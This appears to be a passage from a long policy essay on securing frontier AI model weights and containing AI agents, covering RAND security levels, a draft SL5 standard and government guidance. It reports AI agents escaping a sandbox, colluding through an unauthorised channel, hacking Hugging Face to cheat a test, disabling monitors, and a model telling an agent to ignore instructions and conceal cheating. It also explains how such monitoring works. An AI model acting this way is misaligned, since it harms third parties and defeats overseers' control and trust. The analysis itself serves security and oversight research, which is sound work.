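Suppose, for illustration, that better AI would save a million lives a year, and that a one-year pause would delay this by a year. If superintelligence might kill all eight billion people alive, the pause would save more lives than it loses as long as it lowers the chance of that by more than one in 8,000. Anyone who thinks the danger is near one in four would probably accept such a pause. A 50-year pause would lose 50 million lives, so it would have to lower the chance by more than one in 160.

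The result depends on whether the pause makes superintelligence safer. Wiblin thinks that slowing down while models are around the human level would give companies time to test them, check their work and improve alignment. Without that time, he thinks companies will more likely than not build misaligned superintelligence that can hide its misalignment. But if researchers learned little during the pause, or careless developers used it to catch up, the chance of disaster might not fall. For a model that poses no such danger, delay would lead to more deaths with no gain in safety.

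### A ban also needs measurement

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulating one model at a time is bound to fail because nobody can reliably predict what dangers a model will pose. They fear that under Amodei's proposal companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports.

A ban on superintelligence would face the same difficulty. An official would have to decide whether a system exceeds human abilities across most domains or could disempower humanity, and a system's failure on a test would not prove that it couldn't do either. Since nobody can locate the legal threshold, a developer might cross it unknowingly or stay just below it. The criminal penalties would be especially hard to apply, since a prosecutor would have to show that someone recklessly built a system whose abilities experts dispute.

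The temporary pause avoids most of this problem because it depends on the amount of computation used in training. An inspector with access to a developer's computers and records can estimate that amount without knowing what the model can do. But computation is only a rough measure of danger. Better training methods could produce a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and many models above that threshold may be harmless. To verify an international pause, inspectors would also need access to data centres in other countries.

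A government could therefore enforce a general halt with much less knowledge than it needs to judge each model, though the halt would also stop a lot of harmless work. Under the bill, that advantage would last only as long as the pause. Afterwards, the new department would have to decide which advanced models were safe enough to release, using whatever tests existed by then.

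## How secure the companies are today

Outsiders know little about how well AI companies protect their models. The public evidence consists of the companies' own claims, estimates by people who have worked with the companies, and incidents that a company, a victim or a journalist made public.

### What the companies claim

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began saying that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons. Until then, they had argued that their models were safe because the models lacked dangerous abilities. Now they had to argue that their safeguards kept extremists from using those abilities, which required both blocking harmful requests and preventing theft of the models' weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, compared the companies' claims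 about theft.

| Company | Claim about theft, summer 2025 | AI Lab Watch's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It can stop most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies, but it excludes insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights | Adequate if true, but the exclusion is dubious |
| Google DeepMind | It has reached SL2 | Credible, but too weak for these models |
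| OpenAI | It has "sufficiently minimized" the risk | OpenAI does not say which attackers it can stop; probably slightly above SL2 |
| xAI | It can stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state | Very implausible, and xAI gave no evidence |

None of the four companies claimed that it could stop a state from stealing its models, although Anthropic said it wanted to do so eventually. Theft by a state matters even to someone who worries only about extremists, because the state might then sell the model, publish it or guard it badly. AI Lab Watch notes that the companies avoid discussing this possibility.

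Anthropic's exclusion probably covers a lot of people. Many employees can request access to the systems in question, and a hacker who takes over one of their accounts could do the same. Anthropic added the exclusion just before its policy required it to meet the standard. AI Lab Watch presumes it did so because it could not meet the earlier version. RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders, so a company with this gap would fall short of SL3 even if it stopped every criminal gang.

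These claims are more than a year old, and Anthropic has since described some stronger measures. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article from mid-2026, cites two from the company's February risk report. One allows computers to run only approved programs, which is among RAND's measures for SL4. The other limits how much data can leave the network in a given time. At SL4 the hardware should enforce that limit, but Anthropic enforces it through the network.

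A limit on outgoing data protects model weights because they are so large. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and only ten gigabytes an hour could leave (both figures are invented), a thief would need more than eight days to copy them, which would give the company time to notice. The limit does not protect a research insight that fits into an email.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was tightening its controls over weights and had worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI has published less detail about these controls than Anthropic has about its own.

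There is little public evidence that outsiders have checked any of this. The four organisations that OpenAI let in from November will study questions such as whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether monitoring would catch it. None of the tasks ITPro describes involves testing whether a hacker or spy could copy the weights. The organisations also face limits on what they can publish, even on the subjects they cover. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, thezvi reports. AI companies may well commission private tests against theft, but the public then has to rely on the company's own account of the results.

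The most dangerous models may be ones that customers never see. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing, and models that researchers trained to misbehave so they could study the behaviour. Some of these models may never go through the tests that would trigger stronger protection.

OpenAI is a partial exception. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "Critical" capability, the higher of two thresholds, needs safeguards during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. Someone who stole the weights of such a model could probably make it stop refusing harmful requests cheaply. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse, removed the refusals from Meta's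 much weaker Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

### Where outsiders place the companies

Several specialists have tried to place the companies on RAND's scale. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, gave an "informed guess" that most of the companies were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022. Anthropic's security team then had two part-time members, and it had grown to a few dozen by his talk in February 2024.

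Lisa Thiergart was slightly more optimistic fifteen months later. She co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to make SL5 possible. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that others were much further behind. The most recent estimate, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier companies "broadly" at SL3.

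These estimates suggest that security has improved slowly, but they are all informal. The companies do not publish their security levels, as Thiergart pointed out, and none of the three estimates includes a test that others could repeat. The estimators also belong to a small field and may have relied on the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

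The word "broadly" is also a problem, because a company with good software security but poor control of its contractors has not reached SL3. The article that gives this estimate also describes a series of lapses at Anthropic in 2026 and concludes that the company's basic security was low, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate.

If the estimates are roughly right, a capable intelligence agency could probably steal a frontier model without making the theft a top priority. SL4 requires stopping that kind of operation, and nobody rates the companies as a group that high.

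A company's security level can also fall while its defences stay the same, because RAND defines the levels by the attackers they stop, and attackers are improving. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that takes a month to fix flaws in its software might have been safe from criminals in 2022 but could be vulnerable to the same criminals today. AI companies may face more dangerous thieves partly because of what their own models can do.

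### Known thefts and suspected thefts

AI companies have lost secrets, and people without permission have reached their systems:

- In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.
- An engineer at Google took more than 500 documents about chip design, a case that Thiergart cites because many people regard Google as a leader in security.
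- In March 2026 a wrongly configured publishing system at Anthropic revealed information about its Mythos Preview model before the company meant to announce it. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant.
- In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. This happened on the day the company launched a programme for releasing the model to a limited set of users.

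None of these incidents was a known theft of weights. The people who gained access to Mythos Preview could use the model, but Anthropic could still shut them out, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights. The weight leaks that RAND counted, by contrast, were permanent.

Chinese companies have copied American models' abilities by distillation, according to a joint warning from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Since at least late 2024, these companies have sent millions of requests to models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini and collected billions of tokens of answers to train their own models. They used resellers to hide their locations and spread the requests over pools of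 paid accounts to avoid usage limits. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

The warning is evidence of weak controls on customer accounts, but it shows little about how well the weights are protected, because distillation uses only a model's answers. If anything, it is a small reason to doubt that these six companies had stolen weights, since they would then have had less need for distillation. But an intelligence agency might steal a model and keep it for itself.

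Wiblin says that China may already be stealing the weights of American models, which would give its government more extensive access to them than the US government has. This claim goes well beyond the evidence above, and he cites no incident, official finding or named source. Ladish also said in 2024 that he expected state hackers had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets from an AI company.

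Ladish based this on what states have done elsewhere. Chinese hackers obtained plans for the F-35 fighter by attacking less secure contractors and working their way to better-protected ones. They also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including details from security-clearance forms. He adds that most attacks by states never come to light. Leaked NSA documents name many targets, most of which do not appear in any public account of a hack. These are good reasons to think that a state could steal a model and keep the theft secret, but they do not establish that one has. There still appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model.

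The lack of a confirmed case is only slightly reassuring. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has stolen a particular model, and that such a theft would become public one time in five. After hearing of no theft, she should lower her estimate only to about 26 per cent:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7} \approx 0.26$$

If nine thefts in ten became public, the same silence would bring her estimate down to about 4 per cent. (These figures are illustrative.)

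Criminals usually want to sell what they steal, publish it or demand a ransom, so their thefts are more likely to come to light than those of spies. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ tricked its way into the chipmaker Nvidia, took technical information and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees, and boasted about it online. A gang that stole a frontier model might well do the same. The lack of any such boast is some evidence that the companies can stop criminals, but almost none that they can stop spies.

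### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known failure of containment began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws. The test involved several models, chiefly an unreleased research model. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities, and it relied on a sandbox to keep them away from other people's computers.

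According to OpenAI's account, summarised in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the agents escaped their sandbox, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. They spent about two and a half days of that period inside its systems. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they had been passing messages and files to each other through an unauthorised shared board.

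Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Its investigators believe the agents worked out that the company might store solutions to the test and went looking for them instead of doing the tasks. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked. On either explanation, the agents were cheating in an extreme way, and neither gives any reason to think they were trying to harm Hugging Face.

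The damage was small. According to IBTimes UK, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face reported no effect on its customers' other models and data.

OpenAI's isolation failed first, and its monitoring then failed to alert anyone in time to stop the agents. The safeguards that make a released model refuse to attack strangers could not help much because OpenAI had deliberately reduced them for the test. Such tests are hard to run safely because reducing these safeguards leaves the model freer to use its skill at breaking out, so the test depends more on isolation.

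OpenAI was slow to discover its agents' role in the attack. According to its technical report, it concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day. Hugging Face, the victim, had already publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

In a lawsuit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped the sandbox (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was flawed. No court has ruled on these claims.

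The agents' actions inside OpenAI may matter more for the security of the weights than their actions at Hugging Face. California alleges that the agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Administrators can often reach files that ordinary users cannot. There is no public sign that the agents copied any weights. Wiblin complains that OpenAI has still not fully explained how a swarm of agents took over one of its research clusters, and he wants Congress to question its staff under oath.

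An AI agent's escape is also weaker evidence about theft than it may appear. The agent starts inside the company, on its computers and with software tools its developer gave it, whereas a foreign hacker first has to get in. But both need a way to send data out, so a gap that lets an agent reach the internet could also help a thief. Thiergart advises companies to treat their models as a new kind of insider threat for this reason, and to use containment to buy time while they look for better solutions. She doesn't think any system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely.

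### Other failures of containment

OpenAI and other companies have reported many smaller failures. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such cases, together with reports on six of them. *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (The Indian Express) and *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* (The Business Times) describe several of the cases in the table.

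| Date | What happened | What failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An OpenAI model could not find a source during a test, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it | Alignment; nothing blocked the upload | OpenAI disclosed it 11 months later |
| April 2026 | OpenAI told a group of agents to use only local files, and one of them put files on the public internet to share them | Alignment; nothing blocked the upload | OpenAI disclosed it five months later |
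| Spring 2026 | OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki | OpenAI's limits on what agents may do online | Reuters reported it in September; OpenAI already knew |
| From April 2026 | Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests | Isolation, because of wrong settings | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| June 2026 | OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites | OpenAI's limits on what agents may do online | California describes it in its lawsuit |
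| September 2026 | An OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Network isolation | Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes |

These cases differ greatly in seriousness. Uploading a workbook to the wrong place is more like an employee's careless shortcut than a burglary, although ignoring a rule in the same way could do far more damage if the files were more sensitive. In one of the cases that OpenAI published in September, which is more worrying, an unreleased model in training wrote instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal that it had cheated on a task. OpenAI cautioned that its reports describe single instances and do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

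Another failure involved monitoring. Boone reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do this, a company that relies on monitoring to catch what its other protections miss can't be sure that a month without alerts was safe.

OpenAI had also learned during the summer that the tests it runs before internal use could miss problems. Staff were trying out a model that could work on a single task for a long time, which gave it more chances to do something unwanted, and it failed in ways the tests had not covered. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI says it paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and that it then restored limited access.

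Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there have been. California says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents by mid-November. The 80 cases were not necessarily successful attacks, and many may have been minor. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages.

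OpenAI admitted some cases only after others had made them public. One was an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of free software packages. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the German wiki episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

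Counts of reported incidents are therefore a poor way to rank the companies, because a company that monitors every training run and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. OpenAI's many reported incidents are evidence that its containment failed repeatedly, but they are poor evidence that competitors with fewer reports did better.

### OpenAI's reply and repairs

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying it seems to have been singled out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its research systems. The comparison is fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into organisations during tests. But OpenAI's response does not address the state's more specific charge that the company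 told the public its testing was under strict control when it had evidence to the contrary.

OpenAI's largest fix is to its monitoring, which now covers all of its frontier reinforcement learning runs, its tests and its staff's use of Codex. The monitoring works in layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. First, probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then read its reasoning and check how it uses its tools. If something still looks wrong, an investigating agent reviews the full record and decides whether a person needs to step in.

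OpenAI tested this system by replaying the record of the July attack. The system alerted the security staff about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would probably have been early enough to prevent the attack. However, OpenAI built the system after studying this attack, so the replay probably overstates how well the system would detect a new one.

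The escape in September was a fairer test because nobody had planned it. Monitoring caught it quickly, but staff were slow to stop the job. Control Room, OpenAI's central stop switch, should make stopping faster. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that if the switch itself fails, it blocks all research models from producing output. OpenAI put the switch in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs, and a safety check there could easily disappear.

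OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company's strongest models attacked the rebuilt sandbox, they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate. It is much better for OpenAI to find such gaps in its own test than for Hugging Face to find them. But a more capable successor may find gaps that these models missed.

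Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, said in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI published research in November finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

Most of these repairs address model misbehavior, and only some would also make it harder to steal a model's weights. Cutting research computers off from the internet removes one way of getting the weights out, and tighter permissions leave fewer accounts worth stealing. But a monitor that watches a model's reasoning will not detect an employee who has taken a bribe, and a switch that shuts off a model's output does not prevent anyone from copying its weights.

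## What security would be enough, and who could provide it

A company has enough security when it can stop the attackers who would try hard to steal its models. For a model that mostly writes marketing copy, those may be criminals, and SL3 should be enough. A model that can do the work of a research team would also interest foreign intelligence agencies, and informal estimates of the companies' security suggest that such an agency could probably break in. How useful RAND's scale is to a company with such a model depends on how RAND's researchers matched attackers with defences.

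### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers collected ways of stealing model weights from published work and from the experts they interviewed. They kept a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The resulting 38 methods fall into nine categories and include password cracking, wiretaps, armed break-ins and a military takeover. Some use cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

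The experts then scored, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each method was for each of the five classes of attacker. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic security. Each score is for a single operation, so an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed than the score indicates. For example, if each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds.

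Finally, the researchers placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it stops. They counted a method as feasible if it scored above 1. To take an invented example, if criminals scored 1 for tapping a cable and leading intelligence agencies scored 3, a defence against tapped cables would start at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for all three weaker classes, so SL4 and SL5 include defences that a company could reasonably skip if it worried only about criminals. The researchers also adjusted the lists after further discussion, partly to make sure that another defence would hold if one failed.

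The scores are rough averages of experts' opinions. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about spies, break-ins and suppliers, and about what the strongest states can do. The scale is least certain at the top, where the defences are also most demanding. RAND warns that it may underestimate attackers, because states keep most of their operations secret and can reuse expensive tools. For example, an agency that spends $500,000 on a way into a web browser and uses it against ten targets spends $50,000 per target.

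### From SL3 to SL4

To reach SL3, a company mostly has to change how its own staff work, by giving them interfaces that make the weights hard to copy and by monitoring insiders. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to research secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Their third level adds formal rules for classifying data, a programme against insider threats, a network divided into separate parts and checks on suppliers. They think a developer could probably do all this and still run like an ordinary company.

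At SL4 the attackers are intelligence agencies, so besides restricting programs and outgoing data, the company has to protect its hardware and buildings against methods that criminals rarely have. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that physical security matters more against states, including protecting the machinery that keeps a data centre running and preventing attackers from intercepting the stray signals that computers give off. It also finds that existing standards do too little to protect checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that a company saves in case training crashes. Someone who steals a late checkpoint gets most of the training the company paid for.

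There are still no finished instructions for building to these levels. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists talks on an SL3 standard by RAND, a standard for SL5, and a data-centre framework by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. NIST has also drafted its own publication on AI data centres. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft analyses the threats that future guidelines will have to address.

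### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, has written a first draft of the SL5 standard, dated March 2026. The group's technical side has grown to about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier companies. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion, several years to work and expertise years ahead of anything public. They do not think every model needs this much protection. Their main case is a company close to fully automating its AI research, because a state that stole the company's AI system could use it to build better ones.

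Under the draft, the computers that handle protected models would have no connection to any outside network, including the internet. The weights would be kept in smaller "weight enclaves" within that closed network, each in a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, so engineers could not try out new code on the model. A physical limit on outgoing data would protect each enclave even if every other defence failed. Staff who needed to move more data than the limit allowed would have to carry it on encrypted drives.

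The buildings would follow rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and power equipment stops outsiders from measuring the computers' electricity use to learn what they are doing. Nobody may use wireless devices. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. At least two authorised people must always be present, and anyone without authorisation needs an escort.

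The AI chips would have to change too. In an ordinary server, a chip relies on the host computer, so a hacker who controls that computer may be able to read the model. SL5 requires chips that control their own memory, encrypt what they send to one another and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips don't meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, depends on a separate processor to isolate its memory, and commercial chip security generally doesn't cover physical attacks.

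Staff would fall into five tiers based on what they can access. People in the top tiers and their referees would be interviewed. Those with the most direct access to the weights would also accept intensive monitoring at work and restrictions after leaving the company. Any critical operation on a protected model would need approval from two people.

A company would also have to inspect components for signs of counterfeiting or tampering, and be just as suspicious of outside data. An attacker could plant text on a website, hoping that a developer will train a model on it and that the model will then misbehave when triggered. Because nobody can reliably detect such text yet, the draft calls for more research and would have companies keep incoming data in a separate area for screening.

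Thiergart and colleagues start with these requirements because a company can't add them quickly. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding that they need it. Suppose, for illustration, that a secure building takes two years and a redesigned chip takes three. A company that ordered both in January 2027 would have the building in January 2029 and the chips in January 2030, slightly late. If it waited until 2029 to see whether its models were dangerous enough to need SL5, it would have the building in 2031 at the earliest and the chips in 2032.

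Even the target dates may be too late. The draft points out that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that without a special effort, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Being able to switch on SL5 later lets a company build the facilities now and put up with the daily inconvenience only when it has to. But a spy could copy the weights during the six months before the switch, and the plan leaves each company to decide when its models are dangerous enough to need SL5.

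### What SL5 would cost

There appears to be no published estimate of SL5's financial cost. Shielded data centres and custom chips are expensive, but a developer that already spends billions on data centres might find the lost research time a greater burden than the extra construction.

Some of that lost time comes from the design itself, because a limit on outgoing data slows honest transfers as much as theft. In the earlier example, a thief needed more than eight days to copy two terabytes at ten gigabytes an hour. Engineers training one model across two data centres would have to wait as long to send that amount between them, and ordinary training exchanges data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues say that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that staff could carry drives between the sites once a day.

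The closed network would also prevent a company from selling access to its model over the internet, which is how customers reach today's models. The draft assumes that a company at this stage would earn more from using its model for research than from selling access to it. That may be true of a system that can invent its own successor, but a company that still depended on subscriptions would give up its income from that model.

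OpenAI has already accepted a milder version of these drawbacks. It has closed off its training network and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour than before, and it acknowledges that its new requirements slow down releases. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much SL5 would slow research. If it slowed a company's research by a fifth for a year, the company would end the year about two and a half months behind where it would otherwise have been. Its executives would have to decide whether they could accept a rival gaining that much.

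### Protecting research insights

A developer could keep its weights safe and still lose the highly valuable methods it used to make them. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone who stole a year's worth of improvements could therefore train an equally good language model with roughly a third of the computing power.

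Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain such insights and define five levels of protection that match RAND's. The specialists they consulted thought methods involving people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. A researcher can accidentally give away an idea at a conference or over dinner.

The main remedy is to split up what people know. If no one outside a small team understands the whole method, a spy has fewer people to recruit and fewer laptops to search. But a colleague who could have spotted a mistake may never see the work. At the fourth and fifth levels, a company might also have to vet researchers to government standards and restrict where they travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more when protecting methods than when protecting weights, which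 a company can lock in one place.

A company need not choose the same security level for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. That would be risky against a state that has the data centres to use the insights.

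### The containment practices of October 2026

The first draft of the SL5 standard contains no measures aimed specifically at a model that misbehaves, although many defences against spies would also help to contain one. Three US agencies addressed this problem on 16 October 2026. NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, especially agents that work for a long time with little supervision. (The document calls AI "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells agencies to use that term, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.)

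The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. A hacker's trick counts as an instruction, so the definition covers only cases in which the agent itself departed from its task. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify.

According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in their confinement. A company should give each agent as little access as its task allows and route any permitted internet traffic through a monitored gateway. It should also plant "canaries", decoys that agents should not be able to reach and that raise an alarm if touched. Agents must not be able to alter the monitors or their logs, as California's lawsuit alleges OpenAI's agents could.

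After an incident, the company should stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence. People, and models from a different family, should check what happened. Before restarting, the company should rebuild the system from a clean copy and test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. The agencies also warn against simply training the model against behaviour that the monitor flagged, because the model might learn to hide that behaviour from the monitor.

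The practices describe in detail how to contain an agent, but they set no limit on the remaining risk. Work should start or resume only if "senior leadership" is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Independent auditors should examine the controls, but the company's leaders make the final decision. An executive could therefore accept a large risk to beat a competitor and still follow the practices fully. The practices do at least include a written record of the risk the company accepted, which an investigator could read later.

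Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. The National Law Review article expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. A court hearing a negligence case could ask why a developer had no canaries or had let an agent access its own logs. The rule about senior leadership would help the court less, because a signature shows only that someone was satisfied.

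The UK government took a similarly cautious approach four days earlier. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out the practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent. AISI thinks AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that some dangers now appear while a model is still in development. It wants to help companies agree on best practice that could later become formal standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements.

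AISI also had to apply these lessons to its own tests. In August it reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped with this work, and a private company may not be able to count on such help.

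### What a company can't do alone

A company can pay for shielded walls and closed networks, but some parts of SL5 depend on information or powers that mainly governments have. Staff vetting is the clearest example. An employer can interview a candidate's referees, but it can't check intelligence files for meetings with a foreign agent. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five vetting tiers as the strongest private substitute for a security clearance that they consider feasible, but they leave open whether it is strong enough.

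A company also knows too little about its attackers. It knows about the attacks it detects, while an intelligence agency may know which companies a foreign service plans to target and what tools that service has. Most state attacks stay secret, so a company that plans from published cases may prepare for the wrong attacks.

Suppliers are less of an obstacle in principle, because chipmakers could build the necessary protection without government help. But the work takes years, and a single developer may not be able to persuade a chipmaker to do it. A chipmaker would have a much better reason to start if all the large developers asked for the same features, or if a government required them.

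Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by IFP, proposes a national programme to solve these problems, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and the way a company runs them together. Two White House offices, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, would lead the programme, which IFP expects to take two to three years. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the research group IAPS, recommends public money for neglected research, such as hardening AI chips against attackers who study their electrical or other side effects. It also proposes a standard that starts with current best practice and rises in stages. Governments could then require a given level before buying a developer's services or allowing exports.

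A government's help does not protect a company from that government. RAND notes that model weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. A developer that let officials vet its staff and inspect its network would have less to fear from foreign spies, but it would depend more on those officials' good conduct.

The remaining problem is cost relative to rivals, since competition discourages a developer from paying for SL5 just as it discourages other safeguards. If competitors stayed at SL3, a spy could also steal a similar model from one of them. A shared requirement would solve both problems among the companies it covered, but it could not bind developers abroad.

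### Lessons from other industries

Regulators have faced the same problem in other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, examines seven sets of security rules in US industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. In each case, the federal agency or industry group that created the rules thought that market forces would not produce enough security.

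Mitch and colleagues found that such rules work when an organisation has enough authority and expertise to run them, the requirements are clear, someone can check compliance, and failing has consequences. Where one of these conditions was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. The White House Accord has outside auditors but no common requirements or penalties, so it would do badly by these criteria.

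They then compared four approaches for AI, with the following ratings.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards enforced by government | High; aims to stop states | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation of developers that want to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
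| Self-regulation with some government help | Low | Low | Light |

Only the first approach would be mandatory for every developer of high-risk models. It would require a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department. The institute could inspect companies in person and have government hackers try to break in. A developer could avoid the second approach by giving up federal contracts, and the third by giving up its certificate. The officials or industry groups running those two schemes would therefore be tempted to keep the requirements mild enough for companies to stay.

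The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the "high" for government standards describes what such a system could achieve if it worked well, which it may not. According to RAND's own 2024 report, several foreign agencies can penetrate US critical infrastructure, and the requirements and resources for those sectors do not consistently keep foreign states out. Hackers have also breached US intelligence agencies, even though these have security clearances, shielded rooms and no commercial rivals. A law could probably get most developers to SL3 and push them towards SL4, but it could not guarantee SL5.

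Even the fourth and lightest approach could supply some of what companies lack, because government would share intelligence about attackers and give developers access to its hackers and its vetting programmes. Congress could combine this help with compulsory standards, so that companies would have the means to meet them.

### If open models are only months behind

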